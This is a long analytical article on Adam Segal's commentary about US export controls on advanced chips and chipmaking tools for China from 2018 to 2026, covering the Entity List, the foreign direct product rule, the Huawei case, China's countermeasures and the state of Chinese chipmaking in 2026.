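# Adam Segal on US Export Controls on Chips and Chipmaking Tools for China

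## Who Adam Segal is and how US chip controls work

Adam Segal is a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US foreign-policy research organisation. Since 2018 he has commented on US attempts to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and to chipmaking tools, the machines used to make chips. The US government does this mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The earliest measures Segal discussed applied to two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE and Huawei. Since October 2022 the controls have applied to China as a whole, and a main purpose has been to restrict its compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

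Segal's judgements depend on which rule was in force when he made them. For example, the 2019 ban on selling to Huawei left a large gap, which the government had closed by the end of summer 2020. A comment on whether "the controls" work can therefore be accurate for one year but not the next, and readers need some knowledge of the law to tell when it applies.

### Segal's posts and the record of his views

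Segal holds the Ira A. Lipman chair in emerging technologies and national security at CFR and directs its Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, according to his CFR profile, *Adam Segal*. The *Adam Segal Session Overview* from MIT Seminar XXI, a seminar for the national security community, listed the same two posts in the summer of 2026.

Segal was studying Chinese innovation long before the chip controls. His book *Digital Dragon* (2003) is about high-technology enterprises in China, and *Advantage* (2011) is about how the United States can meet technological competition from Asia. *The Hacked World Order* (2016) is about conflict between states in cyberspace. He also directed several CFR task forces, including one on innovation and national security and one on Chinese military power. Before joining CFR, he was an arms control analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, where he wrote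 about missile defence, nuclear weapons and Asian security.

From April 2023 to June 2024, Segal worked at the State Department as a senior adviser in its cyberspace and digital policy bureau. He led the work there on a strategy document, the US International Cyberspace and Digital Policy. The Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and CFR mentions no work by Segal on them. But the government revised its main chip controls in October 2023, while he was at State, so he later commented on that revision as a former official of the same administration.

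Segal's views on chip controls appear in essays, press interviews, podcasts and briefings. His essays deserve more weight than his podcast answers because he chooses the words and has time to check them, whereas a podcast host picks the questions and often supplies the argument. In CFR's *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*, an episode from early 2025, the host, James Lindsay, sets out two rival criticisms of the chip controls and asks for an assessment. Only the reply is evidence of what Segal thinks. Spoken answers are also imprecise on legal detail. Segal refers in the episode to a last "set of executive orders" from the Biden administration on the spread of AI technology, although the central measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, was a Commerce Department regulation. Segal also moderates CFR discussions, and his questions to guests are not statements of his own opinion.

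### Why a few countries can control the supply

Making an advanced chip involves several companies in several countries. A design firm lays out the circuits with electronic design automation software. A factory, or fab, then builds them on silicon wafers. The fab needs machines to project the pattern onto the wafer, deposit materials, etch them away and check the result. The companies that make these machines buy lasers, mirrors and other precision parts from specialised suppliers.

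Each of these steps has very few suppliers at the advanced end. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that only the United States and a few democratic allies produced advanced chips and many of the inputs. US firms such as AMD and Nvidia design chips, and the US firm Synopsys is a leading supplier of design software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips that other companies design, and South Korea also has advanced fabs. The main toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

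Chipmaking tools are probably the best place to apply pressure. A country that loses access to chips can try to make its own, but it needs the machines to do so. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that these machines can take decades to develop and that the countries that produce them are all US allies. Some of the components come from a single firm.

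The case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker, shows how fast this can work. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was installing its machines when the US government banned exports to it in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the US chipmaker Micron. On the day of the announcement, staff from Applied Materials "packed up and left", as Khan recounts, and engineors from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Khan suggests that ASML, a Dutch company, left because its machines had little value to the plant without the US machines that work alongside them.

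Design software is a similar case. Synopsys stopped sending Huawei updates after the 2019 ban on exports to the company. A representative of Empyrean, the top Chinese supplier, said it wanted to help but lacked the capability, and compared it to a carmaker being asked "to build airplanes or even rockets".

The same concentration also limits what Washington can do alone. If the Netherlands or Japan sells a machine that the United States withholds, the US firm loses the sale and China still gets the machine. Washington therefore has to persuade its allies. By Sheehan's account, it successfully lobbied the Dutch government in 2018 not to license sales of ASML's most advanced equipment to Chinese fabs. The Wassenaar Arrangement provides a standing forum for coordination. Its 42 member states keep a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each bases its own controls on that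 list. But membership is voluntary and includes Russia. Taiwan's legal status prevents it from joining, though it bases its own control list on the Wassenaar one.

### The legal instruments

The basic control is a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, keeps the Commerce Control List of controlled technologies. A company that wants to send a listed item to China applies to BIS for a licence. The effect of the requirement depends heavily on how officials review applications. They may decide case by case, which in the past mostly meant approval, or apply a "presumption of denial", refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve.

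In October 2020, the US export control list included the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but no etching tools. It also left out graphics processing units, the chips developers most often use to train AI models, so an ordinary Chinese company could buy them from the United States without a licence.

The Entity List restricts sales by customer instead of by product. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell US-controlled items without a licence. For a company such as Huawei, this covers practically everything, including items that other Chinese customers can buy freely. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) gives the legal test as "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests,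 or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the organisations it names, so a listed company could use unlisted affiliates to get around it. BIS expected Huawei to do this, so it listed 152 of Huawei's affiliates as well as Huawei itself, in three rounds between May 2019 and August 2020. In September 2025 BIS issued a general rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies automatically. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

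This is fairly simple for goods that leave the United States, but harder for a chip that goes from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. Two further rules determine whether US law applies to such a chip.

One is the minimum-content threshold, which lawyers call the *de minimis* rule. If the controlled US content physically in a product exceeds a set share of the product's value, the seller needs a US licence, even for a sale between two foreign countries. For chips going to China in 2020, the threshold was 25 percent for uncontrolled chips and controlled memory chips, and zero for other controlled chips. An uncontrolled processor worth $100 would fall outside the rule if it contained $10 of controlled US materials, but inside it if it contained $30. US intellectual property does not count once it is part of a physical product. AMD could therefore send a processor design to a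 Taiwanese fab, and the finished chips could go on to China without coming under US controls, however much of their value lay in the design.

The other is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip with no American content can still come under the rule because an American machine etched it. The general rule was narrow because it applied only where the US technology was itself highly controlled, and much of the equipment in a fab was not. The government's main step in 2020 was to write a much wider version for Huawei.

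### A HiSilicon chip before and after 2020

HiSilicon is Huawei's chip design subsidiary, and around 2020 its chips met about a fifth of Huawei's demand. HiSilicon might design a phone processor in China with US software. TSMC would then manufacture it in Taiwan, partly on US machines, and ship it to Huawei. The processor itself would not be on the Commerce Control List.

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List. US firms then needed a licence to sell them anything, including design software. TSMC could still supply Huawei without a US licence. Its processor came from outside the United States, and the US share of the processor's materials was below 25 percent. Neither the US machines, which stayed in the factory, nor any US intellectual property in the design counted towards that share. The foreign direct product rule did not cover the processor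 either, because putting a company on the Entity List did not widen the rule.

In May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule. In an announcement printed by the trade journal AJOT, the Commerce Department complained that Huawei was getting around the Entity List by "commissioning" production in overseas fabs that use US equipment. Under the new rule, a chip came under US controls if a fab made it to the specifications of Huawei or a listed affiliate and used certain US chipmaking tools. TSMC then needed a US licence for such a chip if it knew the chip was going to Huawei. Chips already in production were exempt if they shipped within 120 days.

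Because the May rule depended on who had designed the chip, Huawei could still buy a similar processor that another company had designed and TSMC had made on the same machines. In August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition. BIS explains that the rule then applied whenever a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser or end user, or whenever the chip would go into a product that such a company made, bought or ordered. Off-the-shelf chips now needed a licence too. Khan wrote two months later that Huawei might run out of chips.

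A fab could in principle escape the rule by removing its US equipment. This was hardly possible in the short run, since almost every part of the chip supply chain has significant US inputs, but it is a real concern over a longer period. Sheehan cites industry estimates that building an overseas fab free of the US restrictions would take four to six years. As a precedent, he notes that after Washington restricted satellite exports, the US share of the export market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States great power over foreign companies, but each use also gives those companies a reason to buy fewer American machines.

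### Main US actions, 2018 to 2026

The later rules extend these instruments to all of China and eventually to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The most recent is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). News reports date it to 16 November, when BIS filed it for public inspection. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it took effect on 19 November.

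- April 2018: Commerce bans US companies from supplying ZTE, and lifts the ban in July.
- August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act becomes law and gives BIS its main powers.
- October 2018: BIS adds Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List.
- May 2019: BIS adds Huawei and 68 affiliates.
- August 2019: BIS adds 46 more Huawei affiliates.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designs.
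- August 2020: BIS extends it to other chips for Huawei and lists 38 more affiliates.
- December 2020: BIS adds SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List.
- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools for all of China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the 2022 rules to close loopholes.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
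- April 2025: The government requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The government agrees to license H20 sales.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
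- 9 November 2026: BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

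## Huawei and the first controls, 2018 to 2020

In March 2019, two months before the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, Segal doubted that the United States could hold China back. On a Carnegie Council podcast hosted by Devin Stewart, he gave the Trump administration credit for trying to protect technology at home, but said "there's no way we're going to slow the Chinese down" and that the obvious course was to run faster. Twenty months later, he thought US controls had cut Huawei off from its chip supply and left many governments without a choice about whether to use its equipment. His view changed mainly because the rules changed in 2020, but he had also underestimated what Washington could do without its allies.

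### The 2019 ban

US prosecutors had accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran and of stealing trade secrets from T-Mobile. Western security agencies also worried about its role in 5G, or fifth-generation mobile networks. Segal explained to Stewart that 5G would carry far more data than earlier networks, including traffic between cars and other machines, and that buyers would have to trust the manufacturer more. No large US company could take Huawei's place, and its main rivals outside China were Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung.

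The Entity List ban of May 2019 had serious effects at first. Broadcom, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx stopped working with Huawei, and Google said it would stop supplying the Android operating system and apps for Huawei's phones. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, expected to lose $30 billion in revenue over two years. These details come from *Speed, Disruption, and Scale*, the findings chapter of a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations task force report that Segal directed.

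In *Adam Segal on the US-China Tech War*, an interview from 19 September, Clarke (2019) asked whether the ban had fatally weakened Huawei. Segal replied that it did not look that way so far. Some suppliers had resumed sales after deciding that the law still let them sell Huawei certain items. Others sold products they had made abroad, which they argued the Entity List did not cover. Huawei had also stockpiled components and was looking for new sources.

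The argument about foreign production was legally sound as long as the controlled US content stayed below the 25 percent threshold. BIS also issued a temporary licence that let companies maintain existing Huawei networks and support existing phones until August 2020. At a summit in June 2019, President Trump agreed to allow sales of widely available American components to Huawei.

Segal expected the worst long-term damage in chips and software. Huawei was developing its own operating system, Harmony OS, but it was not as good as Android and lacked the apps. He was right about chips, which the next round of rules targeted. He had told Stewart that China had plenty of data for AI but "doesn't have chips", while the United States had the computing power. At that point he did not suggest using export controls to preserve this advantage.

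### How to judge success

Clarke also asked whether the whole approach was wrong, on the premise that the United States could not do lasting harm to Chinese companies. Segal said it depended on the goal. If Washington wanted to punish Huawei for violating sanctions and creating security risks, the ban had achieved something by damaging and scaring the company. The effort to persuade allies not to use Huawei equipment had mixed results: Australia, Japan and New Zealand had agreed, but much of Europe was undecided. Any officials who wanted to kill the company had failed so far. Segal thought they would need international cooperation, which the United States would probably not get.

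Under this test, the same ban can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The test also helps explain why the goals could conflict. When Trump offered to relax the ban during trade talks, he made it look like a bargaining chip. The Council on Foreign Relations task force thought this undercut the effort to convince other countries that Huawei was a genuine security risk.

The test is harder to apply when the administration keeps adding goals. Segal (2020), in *Geopolitics and Technology*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, traced the campaign against Chinese technology companies mainly to economic competition and security threats. The administration had since added democratic values and human rights. Segal had noticed the shift in October 2019, on the panel recorded in Brookings' *The U.S.-China Technology Relationship in Flux* (2019). Officials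 were starting to describe the Communist Party, the state and Chinese technology companies as inseparable. Segal thought full decoupling could become the goal for people who believed this, though he did not consider it realistic.

### The 2020 rules and the British reversal

In May and August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips, so TSMC needed a US licence to supply them. Segal's assessment soon changed, and on 23 September he told Huang (2020), in *Adam Segal on the Technology Cold War*, that Huawei's future "looks pretty bleak". He said the company was struggling to find suppliers and Chinese producers could not match the technology it had lost. This was a fair description at the time, although Huawei later recovered.

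In November, Segal said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Master Class With Adam Segal* that governments still disagreed about whether Huawei was an arm of the Chinese state, but that "in many ways, the policy question has been settled". The summer's rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC, so he thought it mattered less whether other countries believed the American warnings.

Segal got one legal detail wrong when he attributed the cut-off partly to a reduction in the threshold for US technology from 25 percent to 10 percent. Neither the May rule nor the August rule lowered that threshold. Both worked through the foreign direct product rule, which has no minimum share of US content. The August rule amended parts 736, 744 and 762 of the export regulations, but the content threshold is in part 734.

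A lower threshold would probably not have stopped TSMC. A $100 Huawei processor made in Taiwan with $5 of controlled US materials, for example, would fall below both a 25 percent threshold and a 10 percent one. Under the 2020 rules, the same processor would have needed a licence because TSMC used American machines to make it. Segal was right that Huawei had lost TSMC, but wrong about how the government had cut it off.

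The August rule also targeted 5G. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a sale to Huawei, but it promised to decide case by case on foreign-made items that could support only 4G or older equipment.

Britain was Segal's main example of the effect on allies. The British had accepted Huawei for 4G on condition that they could inspect its equipment and keep it out of the core of the network. In the March 2019 podcast, Segal said British intelligence was no longer sure this would work for 5G, since even the edges of the network would carry huge amounts of data. British officials still argued that they could manage the risk by inspecting equipment, using several suppliers and confining Huawei to the edges. Segal said this argument "really incensed" Washington and had some influence on other European governments.

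The new US controls made the British position much harder to defend. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around whatever chips it could still get, and the British could not predict which chips those would be. According to Segal, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, concluded that it could no longer be sure of the supply chain and therefore of Huawei's security. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks. BIS issued its August rule a month later, so if US controls caused the reversal, the May rule was responsible.

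The China Story's *The global contest for 5G escalates* supports this explanation, identifying the chip controls as the critical factor in changing other countries' minds about Huawei. Replacing the US-controlled technology would probably take Huawei years, and customers would have less confidence in the reliability and security of the result. The British government gave this loss of confidence as the reason for its new security assessment.

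Segal said the British decision began to have a "cascading effect" elsewhere in Europe. But "settled" was too strong a word even for Europe. Germany, for example, did not agree with its network operators on a timetable for removing Huawei equipment until 2024. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, described the American campaign as a mixed success, largely because Huawei was already built into allied networks. Segal made an exception for many developing countries. He thought they expected both the United States and China to spy on them and might as well buy the cheaper equipment.

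The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how a state that controls a central point in a global network can use it to spy on other countries or cut them off. Segal wrote the chapter on Huawei and 5G for the book on this idea edited by Drezner, Farrell and Newman (2020). TSMC's dependence on American machines is a good example of such a point. It is also a weakness in what Segal had told Clarke, which assumed that Washington could not destroy Huawei without international cooperation. The 2020 rules did not destroy the company, but they did far more damage than the 2019 ban because they bound foreign manufacturers directly, without Washington first having to persuade their governments.

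### The case for narrow controls

Segal objected that broad controls would fail to stop China and would hurt American industry. He argued that US companies would lose Chinese customers, and that other foreign buyers would look for suppliers elsewhere once they saw that Washington might cut them off. At the Brookings panel he said he had started from the assumption that the United States might suffer more than China from a technological split, because the American innovation system depended so heavily on openness.

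*Innovation and National Security* (Manyika, McRaven and Segal 2019), the complete task force report, is the fullest statement of this position. Its foreword names Segal as the author, but the report is a consensus document, and task force members endorsed its general thrust without necessarily accepting every finding. The members included people from Apple, Facebook and Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google had just had to stop supplying Huawei. They took part as individuals, but some worked in the industry that the controls were hurting.

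The task force supported banning Huawei equipment from US networks but called the ban on sales to the company "too blunt an instrument". The sales ban had caused significant losses for US technology firms and encouraged China to reduce its dependence on American chips and design tools. The task force welcomed the restrictions on Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker with links to the military, and thought export controls were overdue for an update. But it regarded controls as "necessary but secondary" and wanted the government to draw them as narrowly as possible. At the time, the Commerce Department was preparing restrictions that covered robotics, biotechnology and several kinds of AI, including speech recognition and computer vision.

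Designing narrow controls takes technical knowledge, and Segal thought the government had too little. People in Congress and the private sector told him that officials often designed policies with hardly any understanding of their indirect effects on supply chains. He also complained at Brookings that nobody was coordinating the strategy, and that the Defense and Commerce Departments might be working from different lists of sensitive technologies. In the September 2020 interview, he wanted Washington to identify the technologies that only trusted partners should supply, those that posed little security risk, and those, such as climate technology, on which it should cooperate with China. These categories are sensible, but he did not say which chips belonged in each.

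The Huawei rules don't fit Segal's argument well. They were narrow in that they applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, but they covered a very broad range of products. An industry association asked BIS to exempt types of chips that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier, but BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. In the short run, this broad rule was much more effective than the weaker one it replaced. Segal may still be right about the cost to US companies, but that cost would take years to appear, as customers found other suppliers.

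Segal thought controls mattered less than what the United States did at home. The task force concluded in its report that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it." Federal spending on research and development had fallen from 1.2 percent of GDP in 1985 to 0.66 percent in 2016, and the task force wanted to restore it. It also wanted to attract more foreign scientists and get new technology into the military faster.

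The same reasoning led Segal to defend open research. Since the mid-1980s, US policy had been to keep basic research open by default. A Senate report on Chinese recruitment of scientists suggested reconsidering this, while JASON, a group of scientific advisers, thought clearer disclosure rules would solve much of the problem. Segal placed himself between the two. He wanted universities to be more careful and the FBI to have more money for counterintelligence, but he would have kept openness as the default.

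### Working with Europe

Segal told Clarke that the biggest failing of US policy was its lack of a comprehensive strategy, and he gave trade as his main example. The European Union shared many American complaints about Chinese technology policy, but the Trump administration had started a trade conflict with it. Segal had already argued in March 2019 that it made no sense to put up trade barriers against partners whose help the United States needed.

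There was good reason to think a common front was possible, because in March 2019 the European Commission had criticised China for protecting its leading companies from competition and subsidising them heavily. The task force warned that US tariffs on allies would make a coalition difficult, if not impossible, and would help Beijing play its trading partners off against each other. It also regarded Trump's withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, as a mistake that had weakened US credibility and leverage in Asia.

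American pressure on Huawei's chip supply changed British policy after diplomacy had failed to, so the British reversal does not really support this advice. But such pressure works only where foreign companies depend on US technology. It could not produce the common rules on privacy and data that Segal wanted to negotiate with Europe first and then with countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. It was also less useful against the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, whose governments Washington later had to win over.

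### The forecast of continuity

In *即将到来的中美技术冷战*, the abridged Chinese version of an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published on 9 September, Segal (2020) predicted that US policy would stay much the same whoever won the presidential election that November. Any administration would try to limit the flow of technology to China, bring supply chains home and invest in new technologies. Segal expected a new president to make adjustments, such as working more closely with allies or replacing bans on Chinese apps with stricter privacy rules for all apps.

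Apart from the mood in Washington in 2020, Segal had reason to think the change in US thinking on China was likely to outlast Trump, because by his account it had begun before him. At the Brookings panel he had traced it to the end of the Obama administration, when the president's science advisers described China in a report as a serious competitor in semiconductors. A second report, on Chinese investment in American start-ups, followed early in Trump's first term.

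Segal's forecast was right about the Biden administration's direction but gave little indication of how far it would go. In November 2020 he expected Biden's team to present technological competition as not zero-sum, with clean energy and pandemics as areas where both countries could gain. Two years later the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China.

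## China's countermeasures as Segal described them

China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before the Huawei controls, but by Segal's account an earlier US ban made that goal much more urgent. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred US firms from selling parts and software to ZTE for seven years. ZTE had illegally shipped American goods to Iran and then violated the agreement that settled the case. The ban threatened the company's survival, and the US government lifted it in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine.

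In *Seizing Core Technologies* (June 2019), Segal described a five-part Chinese response to this and other American measures: developing technology at home, protecting supply chains, finding new sources of foreign technology, winning diplomatic support and continuing to steal intellectual property. He apparently finished the article before the May 2019 ban on sales to Huawei, since he refers to such a ban only as a possibility. Much of what he expected has happened, but he did not foresee China's restrictions on exports of minerals and rare earths, which have probably given China more leverage over Washington than anything on his list.

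### What the ZTE ban changed

Four days after the ban, Xi Jinping called core technologies "important instruments of the state" for the first time in a speech. He had already asked for rapid breakthroughs in a 2016 speech on the same subject. In September 2018 he said that protectionism abroad was pushing Chinese companies towards self-reliance, and that this was "not a bad thing". Days after the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, he told a Politburo study group that China must control artificial intelligence.

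The Chinese analysts Segal cites took the ban as proof that Washington wanted to contain China's rise, despite its stated concerns about theft and subsidies. Some also saw an opportunity. Hu Weiwu, the engineer behind China's Loongson processor, thought the government should use it to promote domestic chips commercially.

These speeches are evidence of greater urgency but not of a new policy. The industrial plan "Made in China 2025" already covered chips, and Segal says Xi had continued his predecessors' techno-nationalist policies. The ban probably made more difference to Chinese companies, which had good commercial reasons to buy American parts. Jack Ma of Alibaba compared doing without core technologies to "building roofs on other people's walls".

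### The evidence for the five parts

Segal gave more evidence for domestic development than for China's other countermeasures. China's chip imports passed $300 billion in 2018, up from $270 billion a year earlier. Over several years, Beijing had mobilised $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private money for a domestic industry. China had thirty new fabs or production lines planned or under construction, more than any other country. These figures show demand and spending but don't establish that the effort was succeeding. Huawei had also unveiled a 7-nanometre chip, then among the most advanced generations, but TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan, so it demonstrated China's ability to design such a chip but not to make one.

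The evidence on supply chains was mainly about Huawei, whose leaders feared the same fate as ZTE. The company stockpiled Japanese components, asked two Taiwanese packaging and testing firms to move most of their production to mainland China, and talked to TSMC about moving some production to Nanjing. The stockpiles gave Huawei more time, but moving production would not have helped against the 2020 rules, which applied wherever the fab was.

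Chinese investors were also looking for technology outside the United States. They had put $18.7 billion into 107 American technology firms in 2016, but in 2018, as Washington screened foreign investment more strictly, they made 80 deals worth $2.2 billion. The total value fell much more than the number of deals, so large acquisitions had mostly stopped.

Segal pointed to Europe and Israel as alternative destinations for Chinese investment, but neither came close to replacing what was lost in the United States. Chinese investment in Israeli technology rose from $274 million in 2016 to $325 million by the third quarter of 2018, a gain of $51 million compared with a fall of $16.5 billion in the United States. His largest European example, Tencent's $8.6 billion purchase of the Finnish games company Supercell, dates from 2016, before the American decline, and games are not a core technology.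 European governments were also tightening their investment screening.

Segal expected Beijing to use diplomacy to present Chinese technology as good for everyone and American policy as a threat to trade and security. Guo Ping, then a chairman of Huawei, had already argued that Washington opposed the company because its equipment made spying harder for the US National Security Agency. Bahrain, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had recently signed 5G deals with Huawei despite American warnings, though perhaps more because of the company's low prices than because of Chinese diplomacy.

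The case for treating cyber theft as a countermeasure is weaker. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Chinese attacks on US companies fell for a while, then returned in 2017 and 2018. Segal offered two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement as cover while it reorganised and gave the work to more skilled hackers. Or Chinese leaders may have decided they had little to gain from keeping the agreement with a country that was trying to contain them. Only the second explanation makes hacking a response to American pressure, and Segal did not choose between them.

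### What the 2020 essay added

Segal described the Chinese strategy in more detail in his September 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, writing that Beijing had set up a $29 billion chip fund. He had told Clarke a year earlier that the year's funding was $129 billion, "if I remember correctly". The written figure is more reliable, and the spoken one was probably a slip.

Chinese chipmakers were also recruiting engineers from TSMC, who knew how to run an advanced fab. Other companies were turning to open-source designs such as RISC-V, a free specification of a processor's basic instructions. A Chinese firm can design a RISC-V processor without paying a foreign owner or getting its permission. The firm still needs design software and a fab, so RISC-V does not help with the parts of the supply chain where American controls are strongest.

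The essay connected these efforts to "dual circulation", Xi's plan to rely more on the domestic market while continuing to trade abroad. It also said Beijing was threatening to retaliate directly by putting American companies on an "unreliable entity list", a counterpart to the US Entity List. A company that obeys Washington and cuts off a Chinese customer might then lose its other business in China.

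Beijing gave this approach more legal force in 2021. Rules issued in January allowed Chinese companies to sue for losses caused by foreign restrictions, and a new law in June authorised counter-sanctions. Segal thought that European and Korean firms caught between the two governments might remove American technology from their production. China has since pressured individual American companies, though not always through the list. In October 2025, for example, it opened an antitrust investigation into Qualcomm, as Fortune (2025) reported.

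### Faster self-reliance, but at a high cost

Segal's fullest assessment of whether the strategy would work is in *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance*, a follow-up article from late 2021. He expected little progress on chips in the near term but thought the longer-term prospects were better.

Segal was optimistic about China mainly because American controls had given Chinese companies their own reasons to find domestic suppliers. The companies used to ignore or resist official demands to buy Chinese technology, because American parts were better and helped them compete abroad, but Washington could now cut off their supply. Huawei's Mate 40E phone had roughly 60 percent Chinese components, more than double the share in the earlier Mate 30. SMIC and the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory were testing production lines without American technology.

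State money had also attracted fraud and bad investments. According to one Chinese account, 58,000 new chip firms appeared in a single year. In Wuhan, local government invested 15.3 billion yuan in a company called HSMC. Its founders had promised to start with 14-nanometre chips and go on to compete with TSMC, but they were running a Ponzi scheme. China aimed to make 70 percent of its chips at home by 2025, but one estimate put the share at 16 percent in 2021.

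Segal thought China's investments could be wasteful and still succeed overall. He compared Beijing to a venture capitalist who expects many investments to fail and needs only a few important ones to succeed. He also thought complete self-reliance was unrealistic for any country, and that China's actual goal was to become more self-reliant. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because almost any progress would count as greater self-reliance. He also made a narrower, more useful prediction that China was unlikely to break the American hold on advanced chipmaking tools and design software "in the immediate future".

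### Huawei's recovery

In September 2020 Segal called Huawei's future bleak, and for a year or two he was right. Revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026), and the company dropped from first to ninth place among the world's smartphone sellers. It then recovered, and Che and Chen put its 2025 revenue at 880.9 billion yuan, only about 1 percent below the 2020 record. Huawei was again China's top smartphone seller that year, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*. Segal had told Clarke in 2019 that Huawei would probably survive, which was the better long-term forecast.

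The recovery has been expensive. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 9.6 percent but net profit fell 36 percent, and research and development took up more than a quarter of revenue. BNN Bloomberg attributed the fall in profit to this spending and higher input costs.

Huawei is now also China's main hope for replacing Nvidia. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, which fits the diplomatic effort Segal described in 2019. But leading Chinese AI developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running them. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand,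 and it recently raised the price of one Ascend model by 60 percent.

### Chinese chips and chipmaking tools in 2026

The shortage is mainly a manufacturing problem. SMIC has made 7-nanometre phone and AI chips for Huawei. MERICS, a German research institute, takes this as a sign that SMIC is roughly five years behind TSMC. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells, so SMIC makes these chips without them. An article in American Affairs explains that SMIC instead pushes older ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities, so the share of usable chips is often low and inconsistent.

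Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced memory and packaging as further bottlenecks, with the gap between supply and demand still growing. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in Chinese state media, put SMIC's third-quarter revenue at a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8 percent from China. That shows strong demand for domestic chips, as Segal had predicted, but is little evidence of how advanced they are.

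China's progress on chipmaking tools is uneven. According to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), Chinese firms are now strong in machines that etch and deposit materials, but in lithography they are aiming for about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China also has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not produced any chips by August 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE claims over 90 percent of the key components in its lithography machines for wafer production are Chinese. That figure does not measure how fine a pattern the machines can print.

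China bought more foreign chipmaking tools in 2025 than ever before, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). It was also expanding production of older types of chips very quickly. Five years after Segal's forecast, the hold on the most advanced tools remains, but China has become much more capable in most other parts of the industry.

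### Minerals and rare earths

The five responses Segal described in 2019 would make China less vulnerable to foreign pressure or help it acquire technology. None of them would use other countries' dependence on Chinese materials. Segal came closest to describing such a response in late 2021, when he quoted Xi as saying that foreign dependence on China's supply chains gave it a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability". He did not say which goods might serve this purpose. The same article mentions gallium nitride, but only as a promising material for new kinds of chips.

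In 2024 China generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in February that more restrictions were likely, including on rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. In April China began requiring export licences for seven of them, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

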